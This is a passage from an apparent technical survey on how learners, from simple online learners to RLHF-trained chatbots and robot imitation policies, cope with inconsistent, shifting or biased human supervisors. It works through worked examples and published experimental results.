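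The order of the labels matters as much as the learning rate. If each label is equally likely to come from either supervisor, the learner's typical (root-mean-square) distance from zero is the square root of η/(2 − η), which is 0.23 at η = 0.1. That is over four times the swing under strict alternation. If the supervisors take turns giving 20 labels in a row, the swing reaches 0.78. A developer who trains on weekly batches from changing groups of raters could get an oscillation that shuffling the labels would mostly prevent.

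Another remedy is to lower the learning rate over time. If the nth label has a rate of 1/n, then w is exactly the average of all labels so far, and the values run 1, 0, 1/3, 0, 1/5 and so on, with the swing shrinking toward zero. But this learner is slow to follow a real change of mind. After 1,000 labels of +1 and a permanent switch to −1, it needs another 1,000 labels to reach zero, while a learner with a constant η of 0.1 needs seven. Developers face the same tradeoff when they decide how much to discount old preference labels.

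The running average is an instance of follow-the-leader, which always chooses whatever would have had the lowest total loss so far. Whether this rule is stable depends on the loss. Researchers measure the damage from instability by regret, which here means the learner's accumulated loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. *The Interplay Between Stability and Regret in Online Learning* (2012) proves that if every loss curves upward by at least a certain amount, as squared loss does, the regret of follow-the-leader grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds.

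With straight-line losses, the same rule can fail completely. Suppose the learner chooses w between −1 and 1, and the losses are w/2, then −w, w, −w and so on. After the first round the total is w/2, which is lowest at −1, so the learner picks −1 and its next loss is 1. The total is then −w/2, so the learner jumps to +1 and again loses 1. It keeps switching this way, with the largest possible loss in every round after the first, whereas staying at zero would have given no loss at all. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) uses losses of this kind to show that the regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

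That book and *Online Learning* (2019) both address this with regularization, an added penalty that keeps the learner from jumping. With a penalty of w²/(2η), the learner in this example moves only between −η/2 and η/2. At η = 0.01, its total loss over 10,000 rounds is about 50, compared with nearly 10,000 for plain follow-the-leader. RLHF's penalty for departing from the reference model is also a regularizer, and it probably has some of this steadying effect.

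### A learner that outdoes its teacher

So far the supervisors have had no correct answer to approach. *Analysis of on-line learning* (Miyoshi and Okada, 2005) studies a case where there is one, but the learner never sees it. The model consists of a true teacher, a moving teacher and a learner, each of which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs plus noise. The true teacher's weights are fixed. The moving teacher learns from the true teacher's outputs, but noise and a learning rate of 1 keep its weights wandering around the true ones. The learner sees only the moving teacher's outputs and updates its weights by the same kind of rule as in the alternating example.

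The noise variances were 0.2 for the true teacher, 0.3 for the moving teacher and 0.4 for the learner. Error is half the average squared difference from the true teacher's output. With these settings, the moving teacher ends with an error of 0.5. Time is in examples per weight, so with 1,000 weights a value of 11 means 11,000 examples. The paper's formulas give the following values for the learner.

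| Learner's rate | Final error | Examples per weight to get 95% of the way to the truth, on average |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.30 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 31 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 11 |
| 0.58 | 0.49 | 7 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 5 |
| 1.2 | 1.29 | 4 |
| 2 | grows without limit | – |

Below a learning rate of about 0.58, the learner ends up better than its only teacher. At a rate of 0.3, it is worse at first and overtakes the teacher after 4.4 examples per weight. As the rate approaches zero, the learner's weights approach the true weights, and the remaining error of 0.30 comes entirely from noise in the outputs.

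Slow learning works because the learner's weights blend many past lessons, each of which counts for a little and fades gradually. The moving teacher errs in different directions at different times, so its errors largely cancel, while the part it always gets right accumulates. A learner with a learning rate of 1 reproduces the teacher's latest answer exactly, including the error. Above 2, each correction overshoots so far that the learner ends up farther from that answer than before.

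The moving teacher's average squared distance from the truth, per weight, is η/(2 − η) times the combined noise variance of 0.5, where η is the teacher's own rate. The same factor appeared in the alternating example. The cancellation also requires the teacher to move around the truth quickly compared with how long the learner's memory lasts. If the teacher stayed on one side of the truth for a long time, the learner would follow it there, just as it followed the supervisors who gave 20 labels in a row.

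### Several teachers at once

A panel of fixed teachers who differ from one another can replace a single teacher whose judgments shift. In *Statistical Mechanics of Online Learning for Ensemble Teachers* (2006), Miyoshi and Okada made each teacher by copying the true weights and reversing the sign of some of them at random. They measured the similarity of two sets of weights by the cosine of the angle between them, so 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated. A teacher with 15% of its weights reversed has a similarity of 0.7 to the truth. The learner takes one example at a time, from the teachers in turn or at random, and both orders give the same result when the number of weights is very large.

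Let v measure how much the K teachers differ. If any two of them have a similarity of q, then v = (1 − q)(K − 1)/K. Leaving out the noise in the outputs, the learner's final similarity to the truth comes to

0.7 / √(1 − v + v · η/(2 − η))

Variety among the teachers has two opposite effects in this formula. The term −v is the benefit of averaging, as the teachers' conflicting errors cancel. The last term is the harm done when each example pulls the learner in a different direction. At η = 1 the two effects are equal. The next table gives the similarity for teachers who err independently, for whom q = 0.49.

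| Number of teachers | η = 0.3 | η = 1 | η = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| very many | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

A larger and more varied panel helps a learner whose rate is below 1 and harms one whose rate is above 1. Advice to recruit more diverse raters therefore depends on the rate being below 1. This may usually be true in practice, since a developer would rarely want one example to move a large model as far as a higher rate would, but repeated training on a small batch of fresh labels could have a similar effect.

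Those learners minimize squared error on numerical outputs. The choice of learning rule matters even more when the answers are only yes or no. Utsumi, Miyoshi and Okada (2007), in *Statistical Mechanics of Nonlinear On-line Learning for Ensemble Teachers*, compared two classic rules. Under the Hebbian rule, the learner shifts its weights toward the teacher's answer on every example, regardless of its own answer. Under the perceptron rule, it changes its weights only when its answer differs from the teacher's.

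If ten teachers each have a similarity of 0.7 to the truth and err independently, each misjudges 25% of inputs. The paper's formulas then give a final error of about 10% for the Hebbian learner and 25% for the perceptron learner. The perceptron learner ends up no better than any one of its teachers, regardless of how many there are or how much they vary. A small learning rate lowers its error only temporarily. The Hebbian learner's final error doesn't depend on its learning rate, because its weights keep growing and each new example changes their direction less, much as in a running average.

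In *Statistical Mechanics of On-line Ensemble Teacher Learning*, Hara and Miyoshi (2016) attributed the perceptron's failure to the fact that it learns only when it disagrees with a teacher. Once it has become better than its teachers, most of the disagreements are their mistakes, so the corrections pull it back down to their level. Adding a margin, which makes the learner also update when it agrees with the teacher only narrowly, restored some of the benefit of having more teachers. That benefit grew with the margin, and an infinite margin gives the Hebbian rule. A company that retrained a chatbot only on the answers that reviewers rejected might run into the same problem, since it would discard the approvals that could have outweighed one reviewer's eccentric complaint.

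### When the learner cannot represent the truth

In the models above, the learner could in principle match the true teacher perfectly. In *Statistical Mechanics of On-line Learning* (2007), Urakami, Miyoshi and Okada studied a model in which it can't. The true teacher still computes a weighted sum of the inputs, but it outputs "yes" when the sum is above 0.5 or between −0.5 and 0, and "no" when the sum is between 0 and 0.5 or below −0.5. The moving teacher and the learner can only output "yes" for sums above zero and "no" for sums below it.

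At a learning rate of 1.0, the learner was always worse than the moving teacher. At 0.2, 0.05 and 0.01, it was better than the teacher for a time. Its error then rose back to the teacher's level, though their weights still differed.

Hirama and Hukushima (2008), in *On-line Learning of an Unlearnable True Teacher through Mobile Ensemble Teachers*, used the same kind of true teacher and surrounded it with several moving teachers. Each moving teacher had a similarity of about 0.76 to the true weights and, by the paper's error formula, misjudged about 31% of inputs. A Hebbian learner's weights eventually pointed in exactly the true direction, but the learner still misjudged 38% of inputs. Its rule was of the wrong kind, so it got every input whose sum lay within 0.5 of zero wrong. The lowest possible error, about 29%, occurs at a similarity of roughly 0.9, which the learner passed through before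 getting worse.

A perceptron learner also performed best partway through training, then declined to its teachers' level. Hirama and Hukushima knew of no algorithm that would stop the training at its best point. A developer with trustworthy labels could use them to watch for the error to start rising, but one who has only inconsistent supervisors may not have such labels.

### Errors that surround the truth and errors that lean one way

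The gains from averaging all depend on the teachers' errors being scattered around the truth. In the ensemble model they are, because each teacher has a different random set of reversed weights. If the teachers tend to reverse the same weights, they resemble one another more than independent teachers would. For a very slow learner with a very large number of teachers, Miyoshi and Okada give the limit of the learner's similarity to the truth as R/√q, where R is each teacher's similarity to the truth and q is the teachers' similarity to one another. With R = 0.7, the learner reaches 1 if q is 0.49, but only 0.90 if q is 0.6 and 0.78 if q is 0.8. If the teachers are identical, it stays at 0.7.

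The moving teachers in Hirama and Hukushima's model develop such a bias without anyone building it in. They all learned from the same truth and the same inputs, and their similarity to one another reached about 0.91, whereas independent errors would have given 0.58. With the teachers frozen, even an infinite number of them could raise a Hebbian learner only from 0.76 to about 0.80. When the teachers kept moving, a single one was enough to bring the learner to 1, because its errors pointed in different directions at different times. In this model, a supervisor who keeps changing can be more informative than a large panel whose members all make the same mistake.

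If both supervisors in the alternating example share a bias and ask for 0.3 more than they should, their labels become 1.3 and −0.7, and the learner swings around 0.3 instead of zero. A lower learning rate makes the swing smaller but doesn't move its center. Similarly, if every hurried physician misses the emergency warning in the last line, a bigger panel and slower training will make the chatbot's standard very stable, but it will still be wrong.

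Agreement among the teachers does not reveal the problem either. Teachers would have a similarity of 0.8 to one another if each had a similarity of 0.89 to the truth and they erred independently, but also if each had a similarity of only 0.7 to the truth and they shared many of their errors. A slow learner would learn the truth from many teachers of the first kind, but would only reach a similarity of 0.78 to it with many of the second. To tell which kind of panel they have, developers need an outside check, such as whether the babies whose parents followed the advice got emergency care in time.

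## Feedback that changes as the learner improves

In Miyoshi and Okada's models, the teacher moves independently of the learner. But a learner's past behavior can change how human supervisors judge its latest action, as MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated with their virtual dog.

They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, to train the dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. After seeing examples of all three, the workers watched their own dog make three walks and gave feedback after every step, on a slider from −50 to 50. But the researchers had scripted every walk. On the first two walks the dog was bad, alright or good, depending on the worker's group. On the third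 it was always alright, so the first step of that walk was the same for everyone.

| Dog's behavior on the first two walks | Mean feedback on the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The group that had seen a bad dog differed significantly from both other groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Other researchers had already noticed that trainers give less feedback as a learner improves. Tiredness might explain that decline, but it would not turn praise for a step into criticism of it.

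### Feedback relative to the learner's usual behavior

MacGlashan and colleagues think people give feedback close to the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). V(s) is the average value of the available actions, weighted by how often the learner takes each one. The advantage is therefore an action's gain over the average action taken in that situation, as Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*.

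MacGlashan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with three actions. Suppose they are worth 0, 5 and 10, and the learner already behaves perfectly in every other situation, so these values stay the same as it learns.

| What the learner usually does | V | Feedback on worst action | Feedback on middle action | Feedback on best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the worst action | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
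| Each action a third of the time | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| The best 90% of the time, the worst 10% | 9 | −9 | −4 | +1 |
| Always the best action | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

The supervisor gives the middle action +5 while the learner takes the worst action and −5 once it takes the best. Her values stay the same, but her score changes because she compares each action with what the learner usually does. If the learner treats both scores as measurements of a fixed reward, they look contradictory and average to 0.

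This mistake does little harm if every action gets the same amount of feedback at both stages, because the averages are then −5, 0 and +5, still in the right order. In practice, a learner mostly gets feedback on whatever it currently does, so even a perfectly coherent supervisor can make it oscillate. Suppose the learner keeps an estimate of the feedback for each action, takes the action with the highest estimate, and moves that estimate a fifth of the way toward each new report. While it was still taking the worst action, it picked up estimates of +5 for the middle action and +10 for the best, so it switches to the best. The supervisor now takes good behavior for granted and reports 0. After four such reports, the estimate for the best action has fallen from 10 to 4.1, and the learner goes back to the middle action. If the supervisor reports −5 each time it does so, the learner returns to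 the middle action four times in all before it settles on the best. If she adjusts at once to the learner's new habit and reports 0 for the middle action too, it never settles.

The average feedback on the learner's own behavior is zero in every row of the table. In the third row, for example, it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0. If supervisors really reported advantages, their average rating would not show how good the learner had become.

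The dog experiment fits this account only roughly. The advantage of an alright step is zero for a dog that is always alright and negative for a dog that is usually good, so workers should have been harshest after two good walks. They were slightly harsher after two alright walks than after two good ones, although the difference could be chance. Perhaps they were annoyed that the dog had ignored their training. If so, they were comparing it with the progress they expected, not with its habits.

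### TAMER and COACH

In TAMER, a method from 2008, the learner treats human feedback as a reward and fits a model to predict it for each action in each situation. The learner then takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't plan ahead, because the method's designers assume that the trainer has already considered long-term consequences.

MacGlashan and colleagues designed an alternative, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which treats feedback as an advantage and changes the policy directly. Its basic update is

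Δθ = α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, α is the learning rate and f is the feedback. The last term is the direction to move θ to make action a more likely. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and zero leaves the policy unchanged. The supervisor's moving reference point does no harm, because subtracting the same V(s) from the value of every action doesn't change the average direction of the update.

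MacGlashan and colleagues tried both methods on a small wheeled robot with a camera. The trainer gave feedback with a Nintendo Wii controller while the robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviors in under two minutes each, such as approaching a ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler behaviors but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts, and it tended to forget what it had learned earlier.

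To show why, the researchers set up a case in which the robot should stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. The trainer first taught it to stay by giving many rewards in quick succession, and then taught it to drive toward the cylinder. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed. The trainer rewarded it once for this, and it drove forward.

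The single reward was weaker than the TAMER model had predicted. Suppose the predictions were 8 for staying and 5 for driving forward. A reward of 1 for staying lowers that prediction toward 1, and once it falls below 5, the robot drives forward. Under COACH, any positive reward for staying makes staying more likely.

In this qualitative case study, one of the paper's co-authors trained the robot and deliberately tapered the rewards as it improved. The researchers also designed the ball-and-cylinder case to expose the flaw. The study is good evidence that a reward can make a robot abandon the behavior it was meant to strengthen, but it cannot show how often this would happen with ordinary users.

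The researchers made a more systematic comparison in simulation, running each combination of method and feedback 99 times. The learner had to cross a small grid while avoiding a row of bad squares. One of the methods was Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates the total reward to expect after each action.

| Kind of feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
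| Points only for reaching the goal or entering a bad square | Learned well | Could fail | Poor, unless feedback also counted toward earlier steps |
| Points for each correct action | Poor | Slightly the best | Good |
| Advantage | Mostly struggled, with 14% of runs still failing after 100 attempts | 29% of runs never improved in 100 attempts | Best |

Each method worked best with the kind of feedback it was designed for. This result is weaker evidence about human trainers for two reasons. First, the program calculated the advantage exactly from the learner's action probabilities, which a person can only guess by watching. Second, the simulated version of TAMER used a simplified rule. As printed in the paper, that rule adds up feedback instead of fitting a prediction to it, so the simulated version may have failed for a different reason than the robot did.

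In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) tested neural-network versions of both methods, Deep COACH and Deep TAMER, in the video game Minecraft. Both learned to find a gold block. When the task was to patrol the edge of a room, Deep COACH sometimes strayed into the middle but nearly always recovered, while in some runs Deep TAMER forgot what it had learned and never regained it. The trainers, again two of the authors, gave less and less feedback as the learner improved, which the paper presents as a sign of policy dependence. But most of the early feedback criticized mistakes, so it would have declined anyway as mistakes became rarer.

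### A flaw in COACH

COACH can also misinterpret a trainer's feedback. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later. In the paper's example, a learner can turn left for a reward of 4 now and 10 on the next step, or turn right for 10 now. Turning left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. COACH does not account for γ and learns to turn left whatever its value, so at γ = 0.5 it would choose a path worth 9 over one worth 10.

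COACH can go wrong in this way if the trainer reports immediate rewards, or gives a 1 for the action she had in mind and a 0 for anything else. Shah and colleagues expect it to converge properly if she reports advantages. They designed a variant, E-COACH, that multiplies the feedback at step t by γ^t, and proved that it converges under all three kinds of feedback. The proof assumes that the trainer sticks to one kind, so it doesn't cover someone who rewards correct actions for ten minutes and then switches to rewarding improvement, which seems a natural thing to do.

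Their experiments also show that an algorithm can sometimes learn well even with the wrong model of feedback. Q-learning, which had struggled with advantages in the earlier simulation, handled them well in a different grid, while TAMER again had difficulty. Shah and colleagues could not prove that Q-learning would always handle advantages well.

### Comparisons and the moving reference point

In the three-action example, the best action scores 5 more than the middle one in every row of the table. The reference point drops out of the difference:

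A(s, a) − A(s, b) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

When a supervisor compares two actions in the same situation, her answer doesn't depend on what she expects of the learner, as long as the actions' values haven't changed. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* makes the more general point that comparisons depend less on outside circumstances than absolute ratings do, because a comparison supplies its own context.

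Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, used this idea to correct absolute ratings. They had recordings of 50 people continuously rating a learner as it played three simple video games, for five or ten minutes per game. They suspected that people first reward a learner for exploring and later penalize the same exploration because they now expect the learner to head for the goal. They therefore compared ratings only within five-second windows, in which the person's standard should hardly change, and treated small differences as ties. Reward models trained on these comparisons worked better than models fitted directly to the ratings, at least when the person's feedback was good.

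This isn't strong evidence that standards shifted. Ji and Chen plotted similar stretches of play close together and found that their ratings varied widely, but random error would produce the same variation. The new method could also have succeeded for other reasons, since each window of ten ratings yields 45 comparisons and the tie rule removes some noise.

Misreading an advantage as a reward does less harm if the reference point doesn't change. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) studied supervisors who compare short stretches of behavior by how far each falls short of the best possible decisions, in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. The three actions would then always score −10, −5 and 0, as in the last row of the table. Knox and colleagues proved that a learner trained on these exact scores as if they were rewards still learns the right behavior,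 because the best action always scores 0 and every other action scores below 0.

Small errors in the scores can undo this. If a few harmless steps score slightly above zero, a learner that adds up rewards may gain more by looping through those steps than by finishing the task. A learner that chooses the highest-scoring action at each step avoids this problem. Knox and colleagues argue that chatbot developers have been doing roughly this without realizing it, because RLHF usually optimizes each answer separately instead of adding up scores over a conversation. This may help explain why RLHF works as well as it does even though it relies on a doubtful model of how people choose.

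### What supervisors believe the learner can do

A comparison can still depend on the learner if the value of an action depends on what the learner will do next. A physician comparing two chatbot answers to the parent of a feverish baby might prefer the one that first asks the baby's age, provided she trusts the chatbot to handle the parent's reply. If she doesn't, she might prefer the one that gives the emergency warning immediately.

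*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) models such judgments in the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, but scores each behavior by its total advantage for the policy that the supervisor believes the learner will follow. Its main example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and worse for a clumsy one, so two supervisors who both want a quick, safe trip could give opposite labels because they disagree about the car's skill.

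A supervisor's best belief is the one whose labels produce the best policy after training. Dandekar and colleagues proved that if her estimate of one action's value differs from that belief by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in expected return. With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 lowers expected return by at most 10. The proof assumes error-free labels and a learner that fits all of them.

They also simulated the problem on a grid with a goal that added 200 points and two cliff squares that each subtracted 200. The learner moved at random some fraction of the time, and the simulated supervisor's assumption about that fraction could be wrong. The table gives the average return after training.

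| Random moves the supervisor assumed | Learner made none | Learner made 10% | Learner made 30% | Learner made 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 3.1 | −4.1 | −8.5 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 1.5 | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| 30% | 1.7 | −0.9 | −3.7 | −8.2 |
| 50% | 3.5 | −0.3 | −4.1 | −7.4 |

A correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. In this experiment, underrating a perfect learner did much more harm than assuming perfection, although Dandekar and colleagues emphasize that supervisors often shouldn't assume a perfect learner. Underrating a perfect learner made results 4.4 to 6.2 points worse than the best belief in the same column, while assuming perfection never made them more than 1.1 points worse.

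In one study, 259 participants compared videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first saw a video of the car driving well, a second saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of legal drives, each with a faster and a more cautious option. After attention checks, the analysis covered 46 people per group and only the answers they were extremely confident about.

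People who had seen the crash leaned more toward the cautious drives than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. Judging by participants' written comments, the crash video lowered their opinion of the car, but it may also have shifted their preferences by making them more cautious about driving in general.

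Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling supervisors about the learner's known limitations, or showing them its current behavior between rounds of labeling. Showing them its behavior would keep their beliefs about the learner accurate, but labels from different rounds would then refer to different versions of it, and a developer who pooled them would recreate some of the inconsistency.

### Rising standards for chatbots

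The best evidence that people's standards rise as language models improve comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors see answers from two anonymous models and can vote for either answer, a tie or "both are bad". Chen and colleagues analyzed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed during that time.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. It rose in all 14 pairs that had many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The share also rose by 1.90 points a month among votes from the same internet address, so the arrival of stricter visitors can't fully explain the increase. Visitors who arrived later were also more likely to reject both answers in their first recorded vote.

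The trend hardly changed when Chen and colleagues controlled for the type and difficulty of the prompts, so harder questions do not seem to explain it. On easy questions in English, it was still 1.30 points a month. Individual models did not seem to be deteriorating either. When the researchers subtracted the monthly rise on other models' pairs from a given model's votes, the average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

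Comparisons were much more stable. When voters chose one answer over the other in 2024, they picked the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, with no trend over the year. That share had fallen in the first months of the data, when there were few votes.

The models on the site improved so much that an average one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023. Yet the share of all votes that were "both are bad" was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end. This pattern is expected if people judge answers relative to what they are used to. A developer who tracked only the rejection rate would have concluded that the models had not improved, and one who pooled "acceptable" labels from both years would have mixed two standards.

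Unlike in the dog experiment, the models that voters judged more harshly had not changed, so voters must have taken their reference point from somewhere else, perhaps from newer chatbots. Chen and colleagues favor this explanation but can't confirm it, because they don't know which other chatbots each person used, and the average quality of models on the site rose almost exactly in step with time. A single encounter with a strong model did not make a voter's next verdict harsher, so if better chatbots did raise people's standards, they did so gradually.

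## Imitating several people who do the same task differently

Suppose a robot car has to get around a post. Half of its demonstrators steer 30 degrees to the left and half steer 30 degrees to the right. All of them drive well, but a policy trained to minimize squared error outputs the mean angle, zero, and the car hits the post. If 60% of the demonstrators steer left, the mean is still only 6 degrees to the left.

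Here a compromise is worse than either option because a bad action lies between two good ones, whereas a few of the physicians who disagreed about the fever answer might have accepted a compromise. Roboticists call each distinct way of acting in a situation a mode, and they call demonstrations that contain several modes multimodal.

### Policies that can represent both routes

A policy can keep both routes if it outputs a distribution with two peaks and samples from it. A mixture model outputs several bell curves and a weight for each, for example one curve centered on 30 degrees left and another on 30 degrees right, with equal weights. But developers have to choose the number of curves in advance, and they rarely know how many strategies their demonstrators use.

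*Diffusion Policy* (2023) proposed a method without that restriction. Developers add random noise to demonstrated actions, and a network learns to remove it. To act, the robot starts from pure noise, and the network removes it in steps until an action is left. Different starting noise can lead to different routes, and in principle the method can represent almost any distribution of actions.

Flow policies are similar, but the network learns a direction of travel from noise to action. If z is a noise sample and a is a demonstrated action, the network receives a point on the straight line between them,

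x = (1 − t) z + t a

with t somewhere between 0 and 1, and learns to predict the direction a − z. The robot later starts from new noise and follows the predicted directions until t reaches 1. This training also uses squared error, so at each point the network learns the average of all the directions that pass through it. Near the start, lines to both routes cross, and the average points between them. Farther along, a point close to "left" lies almost entirely on lines that end at "left", so the average points there too. The network averages along the way, but the finished action need not be an average.

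In *WarmPrior*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a squared-error policy and a flow policy on a simulated course with two obstacles, where half the demonstrations passed above and half passed below. The squared-error policy drove straight through the obstacles. The flow policy learned both routes but switched rapidly between them.

### Switching midway

The flow policy switched because every decision started from fresh noise. It learns to pick each route in the right proportion at each moment, but nothing links one choice to the next. If a car picked a side at random four times on its way to the post, it would pick the same side all four times in only one case out of eight.

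Robots usually make fewer choices by planning a "chunk" of actions and carrying out several of them before planning again. According to *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025), a robot that executes long stretches reacts slowly to new information, while one that replans often is more likely to jump between modes. Blending two successive chunks makes the motion smoother but produces poor actions, presumably because it brings the averaging back. Large models have the same problem. *SEAM* (2026) describes how vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements, may plan one chunk for grasping an object from above and the next for grasping it from the side.

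Kang and colleagues' remedy is to start each new plan from the previous one plus some noise. Adding more noise gives the robot more freedom to change its current route. On a simulated two-armed task with demonstrations from six people, this raised the success rate from 23.3% to 34.5%. It also helped on tasks with a single demonstrator, so it must fix other problems besides switching between people's strategies.

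### Losing one of the routes

A policy that can represent both routes may still learn only one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, studied a task in which a robot has to turn a T-shaped block by 180 degrees, either clockwise or counterclockwise. They paired every demonstration with its mirror image, so each training batch was split equally between the two directions. They trained ten diffusion policies that differed only in their random seed. Each policy collapsed to one direction, though not always the same one, and on average turned the block that way in 97.6% of its attempts.

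When the researchers calculated the ideal noise removal directly from the demonstrations, without training a network, both directions appeared about equally often, so the diffusion method itself did not cause the problem. Their explanation is that robot actions have few dimensions and lie close together, so adding noise makes clockwise and counterclockwise actions look much the same. The network then has to learn a subtle distinction between them as the noise decreases. If it learns this too weakly, small accidents of training make every attempt go in the same direction.

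Ordinary training pairs actions with noise at random. Zhang and colleagues instead matched each action to a nearby noise sample in the same batch, so that different regions of noise led to different directions. On three simulated tasks with two modes, this raised the share of the less common mode by a factor of 6 to 15.

### How often demonstrations really conflict

The example with the post assumes that the learner sees two different actions in the same situation. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, doubt that this happens much in practice. They compared flow policies with policies fitted by squared error on 28 robot benchmarks, using the same network designs for both. The two did about equally well on most tasks, including some that researchers had considered strongly multimodal. Flow policies were clearly better only on a few tasks that demand high precision.

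In one test, Pan and colleagues sampled 64 actions for the same situation and had the robot perform their average. On three tasks, this lowered success by only two to four percentage points, although it should have lowered it drastically if the policy had learned two routes. They attribute this to sparse data. Observations have so many dimensions that two demonstrations rarely pass through nearly the same one, so a policy can go left at one observation and right at a slightly different one without averaging the two. When they built a small example in which demonstrations took conflicting actions in the same state, training with squared error did produce an action in between.

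Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, tested how much the arrangement of the data matters in an artificial task where every situation had four valid kinds of action. A policy trained on one action from each of 1,000 situations used only one kind in any given situation, while a policy trained on 100 actions from each of 10 situations used all four about equally. When they recorded 100,000 actions, one per situation was enough for the policy to use all four.

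Sparse data keeps a policy from averaging different people's actions, but only because the policy memorizes which action goes with which observation. It may then change strategy because of an irrelevant detail, such as a slight change in the camera image.

### One operator or six

Experiments going back to 2021 show that mixing demonstrators can harm learning, even if true conflicts are rare. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) introduced a set of tasks known as robomimic in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. For four of the simulated tasks, they collected 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator, who steered the robot remotely, and 300 from six operators of varying skill. In the Square task, the robot puts a square nut on a peg, and in Transport, two arms pass a hammer from a closed container to a bin.

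The table gives success rates in percent for policies that received the exact positions of the objects. Five years later, Kang and colleagues trained the flow policy on the same tasks.

| Learner | Square, one operator | Square, six operators | Transport, one operator | Transport, six operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 78.7 | 52.7 | 17.3 | 11.3 |
| Behavior cloning with memory | 84.0 | 78.0 | 71.3 | 65.3 |
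| Flow policy | 86.7 | 65.9 | 34.1 | 16.3 |

Every learner did worse with six operators despite having 50% more data. The two groups of researchers measured success differently, so comparisons between the flow policy and the others are rough. Still, the flow policy, the newer method, clearly has not eliminated the problem. With camera images instead of exact positions, it scored 11 points lower with six operators on Square and 18 points lower on Transport.

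Part of the gap comes from differences in skill. Two of the six operators were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, so their data contained mistakes as well as different strategies. The harm also depends on the learner. On Square, adding the inexperienced pair's demonstrations to the experienced pair's lowered the success rate of plain behavior cloning from 58.7% to 46.7%, but raised that of the version with memory, which takes recent observations into account, from 66.0% to 73.3%. Memory may help a policy recognize which strategy it has been following.

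### A few incompatible demonstrations

In *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (2022), Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues studied what happens when a new person adds demonstrations to an existing set. Their main example is again a nut and a peg. One operator moves the gripper across the table and then down to the nut, while another moves it down and then across. Neither order is better, and people choose one without thinking about it.

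For the Square task, the researchers trained a base policy on 50 demonstrations from a proficient operator, and it succeeded 38.7% of the time. They then added 50 demonstrations from one of four operators and retrained it. Success rose to 54.3% when the added data came from the original operator and fell to 27.3% when it came from the least compatible operator.

Skill may also explain part of this. According to the paper's appendix, the four were robomimic's two experienced and two adequate operators, and the experienced pair's data gave better results.

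Adding far fewer demonstrations could do more damage. In a task where the robot opens a drawer and puts a hammer inside, the base policy trained on 25 demonstrations succeeded 24.7% of the time. Five more demonstrations from the least compatible operator reduced this to 4.0%.

### Why the damage is local

Gandhi and colleagues argue that the retrained policy follows the original demonstrations for most of the task but overfits to the new ones in a small fraction of situations, and a single such lapse can make the whole attempt fail.

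A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that at the start, 30 original demonstrations move straight across and 10 new ones move straight down, all at the same speed. A policy fitted by squared error heads about 18 degrees below the horizontal. This soon takes the gripper below the original operator's path, into a region where the new demonstrations may be the nearest examples. The policy could then copy the new demonstrations from partway through, without having followed their earlier steps.

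Adding a second operator's demonstrations does no harm when both operators lower the nut onto the peg in the same way, and it can even help in situations the original operator never reached. It causes problems when the second operator acts differently in situations the original operator had already demonstrated.

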